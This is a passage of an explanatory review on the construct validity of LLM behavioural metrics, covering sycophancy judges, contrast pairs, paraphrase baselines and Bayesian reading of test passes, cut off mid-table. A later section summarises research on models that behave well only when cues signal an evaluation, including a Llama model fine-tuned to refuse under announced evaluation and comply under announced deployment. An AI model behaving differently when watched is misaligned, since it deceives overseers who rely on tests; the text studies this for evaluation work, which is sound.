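# Construct validity of behavioural metrics for language models: tests with predicted differences and their limits

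## What it means for a score to measure a behaviour

A behavioural metric turns what a language model does into a number, such as how often it refuses requests or how much it flatters its users. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading that number as a measure of the behaviour it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where testers had the same difficulty with traits like anxiety. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, and a questionnaire about it produces a total whether or not that total reflects how anxious the person is.

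Suppose a researcher wants to know how sycophantic a chatbot is. She collects 300 of its replies and gives each one, with the user's message, to a judge model (a language model that scores another model's output), which she asks to rate the reply for sycophancy from 0 to 10. The average rating is 6.2.

The construct here is sycophancy, roughly a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the case deserves. The operational metric is the exact procedure, made up of the messages, the judge, the instruction, the scale and the averaging. The score is 6.2. If she uses a different judge, she has a new operational metric and very likely a new score, but the construct stays the same. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same division in *Measuring what Matters*, their review of 445 language-model benchmarks. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics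 problems that is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Each GSM8K problem has a right answer, so the marking is beyond dispute even if one doubts that word problems capture reasoning. There is no list of correct sycophancy ratings. When a man complains about his sister and the chatbot takes his side, whether the reply was sycophantic depends on how right he was and on what the reply left out, and sensible people will disagree about both. Saying that a model has a sycophantic disposition is also a claim about what it would do in situations nobody has tried yet, and no answer key covers those.

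### Reliability and the kinds of validity evidence

The 6.2 must first be reliable, meaning that it stays consistent when nothing relevant has changed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes forms of reliability that apply easily to this example. Test-retest reliability means that the same judge gives about 6.2 again when it rates the same replies the next day. Parallel-forms reliability means that the score is still about 6.2 when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Internal consistency means that when the judge answers several questions about each reply, the answers rise and fall together.

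Yu and Rau (2026) measured this last kind in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. About a thousand questionnaire respondents and four judge models rated chatbot replies on six items, one of which was "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the items move together more closely, was 0.94 for the people and above 0.99 for every judge model. The judge models' higher alpha doesn't show that the items measure sycophancy, because six answers that always move together could all reflect sycophancy or could all repeat one overall rating of the reply.

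Poor reliability, however, is strong evidence that a score doesn't measure the behaviour it is meant to. Lin cites a puzzle about what a character in a story believes, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. The original score almost certainly didn't measure a general ability to reason about beliefs.

A metric can give perfectly consistent results and still measure something other than the intended behaviour. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for whether a test measures what it is meant to. Content validity is how well the test covers the construct. If all 300 messages are factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer, the metric doesn't cover flattery about someone's poem. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For instance, chatbots with higher sycophancy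 ratings should also abandon correct answers more often when a user objects.

Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that measures of different constructs should not correlate strongly. For a sycophancy rating, the obvious construct to distinguish is warmth. Yu and Rau's study used replies at five intended levels of sycophancy, from "Critical" through "Affirmative" to "Hyper-Sycophantic". Respondents' sycophancy ratings rose with the level. Their warmth ratings peaked at "Affirmative" and in most conditions fell after that, though in quarrels within personal relationships they rose again at the highest level. So people can mostly tell the two apart, and a judge model whose scores do not separate them is measuring the wrong thing. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over longer conversations, the judge model gives one score for sycophancy and a separate one for acknowledging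 the user's feelings appropriately.

Criterion validity is agreement between the score and an independent outcome that matters. One such outcome would be whether people who take advice from a chatbot with a score of 8 make worse decisions than people who use one with a score of 3. Measuring that would be expensive, so human labels usually stand in for it. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, call correlation with human labels the most widely used criterion in language technology. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy shifts with the wording of a prompt, reports that its judge model matched human annotators on 86.4% of 500 replies, each labelled sycophantic or not. Agreement is harder to reach on graded scores. In *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on chatbots with long-term memory, the judge gave exactly the human score for 27 of 50 samples and came within one point for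 42.

*FIGS* compares its judge's labels with human labels using a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance and counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Judge and human labels agreed at 0.75 on one set of conversations and at 0.63 on a second set that the developers had held back. The human annotators agreed with each other at 0.60. The judge is therefore about as good as another person, but the human labels are themselves inconsistent, which limits what the comparison can prove.

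### Constructs without a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases where no available criterion is fully trustworthy. In one of their examples, a tester wants to check a drawing test against a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". Asked why he rated an easy-going patient as rigid, the psychiatrist explains that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The patient's straightening of the blotter and his drawing are both small samples of the trait, and calling one of them the criterion does not make it a better sample. The same applies to a human annotator's judgement of whether a reply was sycophantic.

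Cronbach and Meehl treated the claim "this test measures anxiety" as a scientific hypothesis. A theory of anxiety contains laws that link it to other traits and to things one can observe, and they called this web of laws a nomological network. Together, the network and the claim about the test yield predictions, which the tester then checks.

Some of the predictions concern groups. Thurstone and Chave validated a scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. People go to church for various reasons, so a perfect match between scores and attendance would have been suspicious. But if the groups had scored the same, there would have been serious doubt about whether the scale measured attitudes toward the church.

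Other predictions concern change that the experimenter brings about. Cronbach and Meehl thought this more powerful than retesting people after experiences the experimenter did not control. In an example they took from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, pupils are coached for an intelligence test. The test looks valid if their schoolwork improves along with their scores, and bad if only the scores improve. The same reasoning applies when a developer trains a chatbot until its sycophancy score drops from 6.2 to 3. Users may now get franker advice, or the chatbot may only have stopped opening its replies with "Great question", which would lower the score without making the advice less sycophantic.

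They gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor one. Even when a prediction succeeds, the construct is "at best adopted", in their phrase, and never proved correct. They also doubted that a single coefficient could usually express how valid a test is.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, found the evidence that testers were offering incomplete, because two measures can agree by sharing a method as well as by sharing a construct. They called every test a trait-method unit, since its scores reflect both the trait and the method. Agreement therefore shows only reliability when the methods are very similar and is evidence of validity when they are very different, with most real cases somewhere between.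 Two judge models that rate the same replies under the same instruction are much closer to the reliability end than one might expect from their being made by different companies.

Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Their example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31. Each correlated at least as highly, at .31, .48 and .47, with the part of an ordinary mental-alertness test that used the same sort of task. These correlations give little evidence of a separate social intelligence. Their full remedy compares several traits and several methods in one table, but even for a single metric, agreement with another measure is weak evidence until one knows what else would have produced it.

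### From testing models to testing metrics

A similar method came to language technology from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which edits a system's input and compares the outputs before and after. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the output. In a directional expectation test, it should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The paper applied both tests to systems that rate the sentiment of tweets to airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed the sentiment label from Google's commercial system in 20.8% of cases. Adding a hostile sentence such as "You are lame." made that system's sentiment score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's.

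This is useful for measuring dispositions because nobody had to label the tweets. One only has to accept that adding an insult to the end of a joke about a delayed flight does not make it more positive, without deciding how positive the joke is on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test items so that the right answer changed. For example, a true caption about two similarly coloured dogs in a picture becomes false when "dogs" is changed to "cats". The team built these contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original items, by up to 25%. The paper also notes that a contrast set can show that a model fails on items similar to the original, but cannot confirm that it gets all such items right, because nobody can label every possible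 one.

Both projects put models on trial. More recent work uses the same device to put the metric on trial, which is a short step, since a sentiment system and a judge model do the same job: text goes in and a score comes out. Ryan and colleagues wrote the step down as two formulas. Take N outputs, and for each one make a worse version and another version of equal quality. Then, with all scores on a common scale,

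Sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[score of worse version < score of original]

Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |score of original − score of equal version|

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is therefore the share of outputs whose score fell by any amount, and stability is 1 minus the average size of a shift that should not have happened.

A judge needs to be tested for both stability and sensitivity, because one that answers 5 to everything is perfectly stable. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that real judge models come close to this. They asked seven of them whether scientific claims overreached the evidence. With the cut-offs set so that harmless edits rarely mattered, the verdict stayed the same under 94.5% of harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that altered how far the claim went. Chen and colleagues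 knew of no earlier measurement of the second figure for judges, though Ryan and colleagues had published something close to it in *AutoMetrics* eight months before. The later study has the advantage that human annotators decided what each edit did to the claim, whereas *AutoMetrics* used a language model to produce the worse versions.

### A contrast pair for the sycophancy score

A sensitivity test checks that the score changes when someone changes the behaviour on purpose. Chen and colleagues' second figure is one, since their formula counts any change of verdict. An expected-direction check is stricter because the researcher predicts which way the score will move, and only movement in that direction counts, as in Ryan and colleagues' first formula. A stability check tests whether the score stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. A known-groups test compares groups that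 differ in the construct according to other evidence, as with the churchgoers. With language models, the groups might be a chatbot before and after training on flattering replies. The trained chatbot would be a model organism, which is a model that researchers have made to show a known behaviour.

Most of these tests use a contrast pair, meaning two prompts, replies or models that differ in the construct and ideally in nothing else. In one pair for the 0-to-10 rating, a user writes, "We are sending a survey to 400 customers tomorrow, and nobody outside the team has read the questions. I think a trial run would be a waste of time. What would you do?" The chatbot replies, "I would skip the trial run. The questions are probably fine, and you will have your answers a week sooner." To make the second half of the pair, the researcher changes "a waste of time" to "worth the time" and leaves the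 reply unchanged.

In the first version, the chatbot agrees with the user's bad idea without evidence. In the second, the same reply contradicts the user, so it is not sycophantic, though it may have other faults. If the score measures sycophancy, it should fall, say from 7 to 2. Reply length, politeness and the quality of the advice are nuisance variables, which are things other than the construct that can change a score. They cannot explain the fall, because the reply is identical in both versions.

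The researcher still needs a manipulation check, which is separate evidence that the edit did what she thinks it did. She could show both versions to a few people who haven't seen the scores and ask them in which one the chatbot gives in to the user. She also needs to know how much the score moves when the wording changes but the substance doesn't. Changing "a waste of time" to "not worth the time", for example, should barely move the rating. The typical movement over many such rewordings is the paraphrase baseline. A five-point fall stands out against a baseline of half a point, but not much against a baseline of four.

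Even so, a judge model that responded only to agreement would pass. It would give a high score when the chatbot sides with the user and a low one when it does not, so the score would fall from 7 to 2 as predicted. To detect such a judge, she needs a third version, in which the user favours a trial run and the chatbot agrees because no outsider has read the questions. This is good advice that the user happens to like, so a measure of sycophancy should rate it low, while a measure of agreement will rate it high.

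Yu and Rau ran an expected-direction check on judge models, and it has a similar weakness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the replies at the five levels. Three experts reviewed the replies beforehand, and respondents' ratings rose with the level, which served as a fuller manipulation check. Each of the four judge models rated every reply 100 times without being told its level, and their ratings also rose with the level. But the level definitions prescribe a tone as well as a degree of validation, and the top level's tone is effusive and flattering. A judge that reacted only to gushing adjectives could have produced much the same rise.

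## What a predicted difference can and cannot show

A judge model that reacts to gushing adjectives and one that detects sycophancy can both pass the same expected-direction check, so a pass doesn't show which one a researcher has. How much she learns from a pass depends less on the size of the difference than on what besides sycophancy differed between the two items in each pair.

### The mean difference and what it mixes together

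Suppose she has n contrast pairs. In each pair she subtracts the score of the less sycophantic version from the score of the more sycophantic one and calls the result d. Her test statistic is the mean of these differences:

D = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

She predicts that D is greater than zero. If 40 pairs give a mean of 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.4, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.6. The whole interval is above zero, so the metric passes.

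The sensitivity measure in *AutoMetrics*, by Ryan and colleagues, uses only the sign of each difference, so a judge that scored at random would get about 50%. Their stability measure uses the size of the shifts, so a metric can do well on both measures and still have a serious fault. For example, a metric on a scale from 0 to 1 might fall by 0.02 whenever a reply gets worse and move by 0.05 whenever someone rewords it. Its sensitivity would be 100% and its stability 95%, even though rewording a reply changes the score more than making it worse does.

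The mean difference keeps the size, but it lumps together everything that changed between the two versions. A simple model of the score makes this visible:

m = aB + cN + error

B is the amount of the behaviour in a reply, and N is the amount of some nuisance variable, such as length. The coefficients a and c give the number of points that one unit of each adds to the score. A good metric has a large a and a c close to zero. If the errors average out, the expected difference is

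E[D] = a·ΔB + c·ΔN

where ΔB and ΔN are the average changes in behaviour and nuisance between the two versions.

In the customer survey pair, the chatbot's reply was the same both times, so length and tone did not differ. That works only when the sycophancy depends on how the reply fits the user's opinion. To test for flattery, the researcher has to write one flattering reply and one plain reply, and the flattery adds words. Suppose her flattering replies are 80 words longer on average and the judge adds 0.02 points per word. Length alone then raises the score by 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 points, even if a = 0 and the judge does not respond to flattery at all. Since 1.6 lies within the interval from 1.0 to 2.6, a judge that responded only to length would also have passed her test.

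She can separate the two terms with a contrast that changes only length, by padding the plain replies with 80 words of neutral detail. If the score rises by 1.6, then c is 0.02 per word. Subtracting 1.6 from the 1.8 she saw with the flattering replies leaves 0.2, which is the value of a if the step from plain to flattering counts as one unit of B. Length then accounts for eight-ninths of the original difference.

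Even the 0.2 is uncertain, because the subtraction carries the sampling error of both contrasts. If the length contrast also has 40 pairs with the same spread, the interval for *a* runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.3, so *a* could easily be zero, although the result was a clear pass before the subtraction.

She could also reverse the length difference by writing flattering replies that are 80 words shorter than the plain ones. The expected difference is then 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4. Averaging this with the 1.8 from the longer flattering replies gives 0.2 again, so she doesn't need a separate estimate of c.

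This correction assumes that 80 extra words change the score of a flattering reply by the same amount as that of a plain one, and that the padding contains no flattery. It also covers only the nuisances that someone thought of. Length is easy to guess, but in one measure of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, the nuisance turned out to be accuracy.

### How much a pass is worth

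Bayes' rule turns these worries into numbers. In its odds form,

odds after = odds before × P(result | valid) / P(result | invalid)

Two categories, valid and invalid, are enough to show how the evidence works, although validity is a matter of degree and a metric with a = 0.2 fits neither category.

Suppose a valid metric passes the test 95% of the time and an invalid one passes 50% of the time, because its score has to move in one direction or the other. A pass then multiplies the odds that the metric is valid by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. A researcher who starts at even odds ends up about 66% confident that the metric is valid after a pass and 9% confident after a failure, so the test is decent for rejecting bad metrics but poor for confirming good ones.

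The test is even less informative when the nuisance pushes the score in the predicted direction, as length did above. An invalid metric might then pass 90% of the time. A pass would multiply the odds that the metric is valid by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 51%. A failure would only halve the odds.

Repeating a weak test adds little evidence when the repeats share a fault. Five independent passes, each multiplying the odds that a metric is valid by 1.9, would together multiply them by about 25. But suppose invalid metrics pass half the time because half of them reward long replies and half penalise them, and the flattering reply is the longer one in all five contrasts. A metric that rewards length then passes all five. The chance that an invalid metric passes every test is 50%, not the 3% that independence would give, so the five passes together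 can multiply the odds by at most 2. Adding more contrasts in which the flattering reply is longer would not raise that limit.

A single contrast in which the flattering reply is shorter provides far stronger evidence of validity. An invalid metric that passed the other five must give longer replies higher scores, so perhaps it passes this one 10% of the time. If a valid metric passes it 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the metric is valid by 9.5.

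### Meehl's argument about directional predictions

Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author in 1955, argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that, with a large enough study, a worthless theory will correctly predict the direction of a difference about 50% of the time. He thought that hardly any two quantities in psychology are exactly unrelated, so a large enough study will almost always detect a difference in one direction or the other. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, and 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, were statistically significant.

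Better data therefore makes the test easier for a worthless theory to pass. In a small study, noise hides the difference and the theory usually fails. As the study gets larger, the theory's chance of passing rises towards one half. Meehl contrasted this with physics, where a theory typically predicts a value, so more precise measurement makes a wrong theory more likely to fail.

Contrast pairs for language models are among the easiest data to produce, so his argument applies with some force. The judge in the example needed a mean difference of almost 0.8 points to pass with 40 pairs, but needs only about 0.05 with 10,000. At 0.02 points per word, flattering replies that are three words longer than the plain ones will usually be enough for it to pass.

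Predicting more than a direction can give stronger evidence. For the customer survey, the researcher might predict that the rating falls by 4 to 6 points when the user favours the trial run, that it moves by less than half a point when "a waste of time" becomes "not worth the time", and that it stays low when the chatbot agrees with a good idea and gives a reason. Even a valid metric may meet each of these riskier predictions only 80% of the time. But if an invalid metric meets each only 20% of the time, three successes multiply the odds that the metric is valid by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

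That figure again depends on the faults being different. A judge that responds only to agreement fails when the chatbot agrees with a good idea, and a judge that answers 5 to everything fails immediately, so no judge with an obvious fault passes all three. The prediction that the score will barely move also comes closest here to a physicist's predicted value, because more data will expose a judge whose score moves by 0.6.

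Few theories of sycophancy can explain why a score should fall by 4 to 6 points rather than 2 to 3. If a researcher picks the range after looking at some pilot scores, it mostly reflects how her judge assigns scores. Predictions that replies will score in a particular order, or that a change will not affect the score, are easier to defend.

### When a failure counts against a metric

A good metric can fail the test, so a pass is "necessary but not sufficient" for validity, as people often describe it, only under certain conditions. In the linear model, a metric with a positive *a* will show a positive difference if the edit increased the behaviour, the nuisance did not have a larger effect in the opposite direction, and there were enough pairs to detect the difference.

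A metric may fail the test because the edit did not work, which has happened even in a study that fixed its predictions in advance. If readers take the flattering reply as sarcasm, ΔB is close to zero and a good metric should show no difference. A manipulation check is therefore as important when a metric fails as when it passes.

For the short flattering replies, a nuisance pulled the score the other way, so it fell by 1.4 although a was 0.2. This means that nobody should use the judge's raw score on replies of different lengths, but it doesn't show that the judge ignores flattery altogether.

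With ten pairs and a standard deviation of 2.4, the interval extends about 1.7 points on either side of the mean. A metric with a true difference of 1 point will usually fail a test of this size, and detecting that difference four times in five takes nearly 50 pairs. If a metric should have moved by a point or more, an interval from −0.1 to 0.2 is evidence against the metric, while an interval from −0.7 to 2.7 is little evidence either way.

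### Direction is the easy part

The calculation above assumed 50%, which probably makes the test look more informative than it is for scores produced by language models. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, introduced Chiron, a language model fine-tuned to score people on 109 psychological constructs from their writing or questionnaire answers. As part of validating it, they edited the evidence about a person so that it pointed to a high level of a construct instead of a low one, and checked whether the score went up.

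Chiron's score rose every time, for both questionnaire answers and short first-person narratives. But Ye and colleagues ran the same test on four models without Chiron's training: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model they had built Chiron from. Those models got the direction right in 96.5% to 99.3% of the questionnaire cases and 98.5% to 99.7% of the narrative cases. When the team inserted a high or low narrative into a real person's otherwise unchanged records, Chiron got the direction right in 93.8% of cases and the others in 87.6% to 96.4%, so at least one general-purpose model did better than Chiron.

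The same models differed much more from one another, and did much worse, on other tests. When Ye and colleagues compared the scores with the writers' own questionnaire results in five datasets, the average correlation was 0.39 for Chiron and between 0.32 and 0.35 for the other four models. Replacing irrelevant background statements moved the other models' scores 1.8 to 3.6 times as far as Chiron's. Low correlations with self-reports don't prove that the scores are bad, because people misjudge themselves and a handful of online posts may contain little evidence of anxiety. Still, the direction test, with success rates near 99%, revealed neither the low correlations nor the models' different sensitivity to irrelevant statements.

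The test separated the models better when it required more than a difference in the predicted direction. Ye and colleagues also graded the evidence into four levels, from low to high, and counted how often the score rose from one level to the next. For questionnaire answers, Chiron's score rose at 99.4% of these steps, while the other models' scores rose at between 67.2% and 94.0% of them.

One of their case studies shows that a model can be right about the first and last versions of a person but wrong about the versions in between. They gave the untuned Qwen model notes about a person whose habits became more organised over four versions, and asked how much that person would enjoy maintaining employee records, from 1 to 5. Its expected answers were 1.12, 1.11, 1.25 and 4.96. Chiron's were 2.26, 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35. Both models would pass a check that compares only the first version with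 the last.

Another version of this problem arose when Ye and colleagues used the models to simulate participants in 15 published experiments. The four models other than Chiron predicted the direction of 78.6% to 83.3% of the human effects, but their average error in the size of an effect was between 0.80 and 3.90 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. These models still beat Chiron on a score for predicting which results would be statistically significant. Most of the published results were significant, and the score gave no credit for recognising the ones that were not. Models that found an effect almost everywhere therefore did well, even though they correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the null results, compared with 14 for Chiron. A validation that tests only contrasts where the metric should change has the same weakness, because a metric that changes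 in response to anything would do well.

Ryan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their metrics gave a deliberately worsened output a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. On the same three datasets, with Qwen3-32B as the judge model, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between their metrics and human ratings was only 0.32, 0.34 and 0.37. Part of the gap must come from the test material, because it's easier to notice a sabotaged travel plan than to rank two ordinary ones, but people want the metric for ranking ordinary outputs.

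### How far rewording alone moves the answer

Length is a nuisance variable that can be measured. Wording is harder to define and measure, and it varies in every edited prompt. Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing some words, and language models react even to wording changes that don't alter the meaning.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much this matters using 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. They counted how often a model changed its answer when they swapped every gendered term, and how often it did so when GPT-5.2 reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning. A small model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and in 14.1% after the rewording. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9%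 rate alone does not show that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

That 14.1% is the paraphrase baseline. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer for 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases. This difference was significant, so the larger model probably reacts to gender, but the effect is closer to 1.4 percentage points than to 7.4.

Yang and colleagues describe a gender swap as a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. The edit delivers the change of gender together with changes in word frequency, rhythm and whatever else the model picks up. Since one cannot give the first without the rest, they estimate what the rest does by itself. For each prompt, they compute

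Δᵢ = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, rewording)

where d measures how far the model's answer probabilities have shifted, and they test whether the average is above zero.

The rewording has to change as much of the text as the targeted edit does. When the team reworded 5% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) in a set of patient descriptions, the small model changed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases. When they reworded 60%, it changed its advice in 14%. They therefore matched each rewording to the share of tokens the targeted edit had changed.

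They used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, an earlier study in which changes to patients' gender and writing style appeared to affect language models' treatment decisions. Their 120 tests covered four kinds of edit, three medical decisions, five statistics and two models. Only 5 tests were statistically significant, all for the smaller model and "colourful" language (exclamations and words like "really"). No gender edit had a significant effect.

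The results depended on the choice of baseline. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler one, which added an irrelevant sentence about a family member to the start of the prompt. Against that baseline, the colourful style looked significant for the larger model too. But the style edit changed many more words than the added sentence did, so the size of the edit probably explains part of the apparent effect. Repeating an unchanged prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance is an even weaker control. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 moved the answers more than chance variation did, but 12 of those 14 failed the test against the paraphrase baseline.

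To check that such a strict comparison could still detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the baseline. They also found a subtler effect when they asked two models whether short professional biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by nearly two-fifths. Yet for the larger of these two models, the swap changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, because most biographies were far from the borderline between the two answers.

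The biographies show why direction still matters. A flip rate counts changes in either direction, so the gender swap has to cause clearly more flips than rewording alone does. In a mean signed difference, upward and downward shifts cancel, which can reveal a small consistent shift. Expected-direction checks have this advantage because they use signed differences. But wording effects cancel only if they vary from pair to pair. If the researcher makes the same replacement in every pair, any oddity of that phrase moves all her scores the same way, and even ten thousand pairs will not average it out.

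Wording effects can also be systematic. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns, then added a little context that should have made no difference. The choices shifted substantially and consistently, and correlations with gender stereotypes found without the context weakened or disappeared. A researcher who had predicted those correlations would have confirmed them with the original sentences but might not have done so with the added context.

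If a paraphrase changes the meaning, it adds real effects to the paraphrase baseline and makes the test too strict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out in medicine, where a slight change of emphasis can make a patient seem less reliable. They therefore conclude from their null results only that they could not distinguish gender edits from paraphrases, not that gender has no effect. *Say It Another Way* (2025), a framework for auditing models with paraphrases, limits the problem by requesting one narrow type of change at a time. For instance, its instruction to vary prepositions also forbids replacing other words with synonyms.

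Fewer studies of this kind have examined evaluations of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 2026, participants in a training course spent five days rewording three such evaluations, of honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, and ran them on 14 models. They used 26 variations, from typos to changes of sentiment. They kept to two or three original prompts per evaluation so that they could run each original 20 times and each variation 4 times.

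The results were very noisy. Many scores were close to 0 or 1, which left them little room to change. More capable models' scores were not reliably more stable, and deeper changes to a prompt did not reliably have larger effects. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording a prompt changed almost every model's scores more than repeating it did. The clearest result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical raised sycophancy scores, especially for weaker models. However, the participants worried that they had cherry-picked this result, and asking about a hypothetical case arguably changes more than the wording. Seven original prompts are too few to establish how large a typical paraphrase baseline is for alignment evaluations, but the results are a reason to measure one before attributing, say, a two-point rise in sycophancy to a framing or a persona.

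### Models that look the same in every test

So far we have considered whether a score tracks observed behaviour. Calling a model "sycophantic" or "shutdown-resistant" also implies something about how it behaves outside the test, and no contrast pair can fully settle whether that is true. Santos-Grueiro (2026) stated this limit formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*.

He describes a model by a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of each action a given the conversation history h and a cue z available to the model. The cue is anything that correlates with being tested, such as the style of a prompt. His theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories, that some of the possible policies depend on the cue, and that at least two possible policies agree on everything the evaluator sees but differ somewhere else. Those two policies produce the same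 distribution of test results, so no procedure that uses only those results can determine which one the model has.

He illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surrounded the bridge. A robust agent failed in 0.009% of test runs, and an agent that was careful only when it saw plenty of guardrails failed in 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%.

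The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, that two policies agree on every tested history and differ elsewhere. The tests cannot distinguish such policies, and the proof hardly needs the cue. The cue makes such a pair believable, because a model that can recognise a test has a simple way to behave differently outside it. The theorem does not address how plausible the bad policy is compared with the good one. Similarly, the fact that a bridge has carried every lorry so far does not by itself prove that it will carry the next one, so engineers also rely on a theory of how bridges work.

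Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than a universal impossibility. Tests can still find bad behaviour, because if a model resists shutdown in a test, we know that it will do so in at least one situation. Tests can also bound how often a behaviour occurs under the conditions they cover. The theorem concerns only evidence from behaviour, so it doesn't exclude evidence from a model's internal workings or from how its developers trained it, although he regards interpreting internal features as an open problem.

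He also derives a limit on how different behaviour can be in tests and in real use. If the model can tell the two apart only through the cue, then

V ≤ √(2·I)

V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action between tests and real use, and I is the mutual information between the cue and the setting, or roughly how much the cue reveals about the setting. If I is 0.005 nats, V is at most 0.1, so a behaviour that appears in 4% of test runs can appear in at most 14% of real ones. The formula stops being useful when I reaches 0.5, because the limit it gives is then 1, and V can never exceed 1. When the two settings are equally common, a cue that identifies a test with certainty has an I of 0.69. The limit therefore helps only when tests closely resemble real use. It also applies only to average behaviour, so neither percentage may hold in a rare and dangerous situation.

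To show that real language models can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to print a refusal label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a compliance label when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the exact instructions from training, it chose the right label every time. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model printed the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two-thirds. He reads this as further evidence that test results are a fragile guide to the underlying policy. But an evaluator who had only reworded the evaluation instructions would also have noticed a problem, because the model that had seemed to refuse consistently gave no valid label in 982 of the 1,440 cases with reworded evaluation instructions.

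## An edited-prompt study with predictions fixed in advance

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, tested a metric that scores how users phrase requests for advice. They wrote down how each edit to a prompt should change the score, then made the edits. Because the metric does not score a language model's replies, the results have no direct bearing on sycophancy or refusals. The study is still instructive because they reported the test in unusual detail, including the predictions that failed.

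### Six factors and their names

Baek and colleagues started with 16,447 messages from public chat logs in which users asked for advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, marked every "span" in each message and rated how specific it was. A span is a stretch of text that expresses one thing, such as a preference or a requirement. The researchers used these tags and some simple counts to compute 19 numerical features for each message, such as its length and its number of spans per token.

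Factor analysis looks for a smaller set of hidden scores that would explain why these features rise and fall together. It treats each feature as a weighted sum:

feature = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λ₆F₆ + error

The F's are the message's scores on the factors. The λ's, called loadings, measure how strongly the feature is associated with each factor. To decide how many factors to keep, Baek and colleagues ran the same calculation on random numbers and kept only factors that accounted for more variation than their random counterparts. The sixth factor narrowly qualified, at 1.042 against 1.026 for its random counterpart, and the seventh did not.

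The calculation does not name the factors, so Baek and colleagues named each one after the features whose loadings on it were above 0.30 or below −0.30. For one factor, the only large positive loadings (0.90 and 0.89) belonged to two versions of the number of spans per token, so the researchers called it "density".

That rule is sensible, but a name chosen from a table afterwards can still be wrong, and they had already made two such mistakes. In an earlier draft, they had included the same measure of hedging twice under different labels. The two copies moved together and produced a separate hedging factor, which disappeared when one copy was removed. They had also misread a 1-to-5 scale of how settled a user's preferences were and taken the result as support for a theory of consumer choice.

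Their first check on the tagger was unlikely to catch such errors. They wrote ten prompts of four kinds and predicted, for example, that a request for a laptop with 32GB of memory and a maximum weight would get a higher specificity rating than a request for a cosy café. All four predictions held, but the prompts differed in topic and vocabulary as well as specificity, and they checked individual features rather than the factors.

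### Eight edits and three criteria

For the later test, Baek and colleagues edited real prompts in the way a factor's name describes and checked whether that factor's score changed as predicted from the name. They used eight kinds of edit and 180 pairs of original and edited prompts.

| Edit | Change to the prompt | Target factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad | Adds filler without content | Density | Passed |
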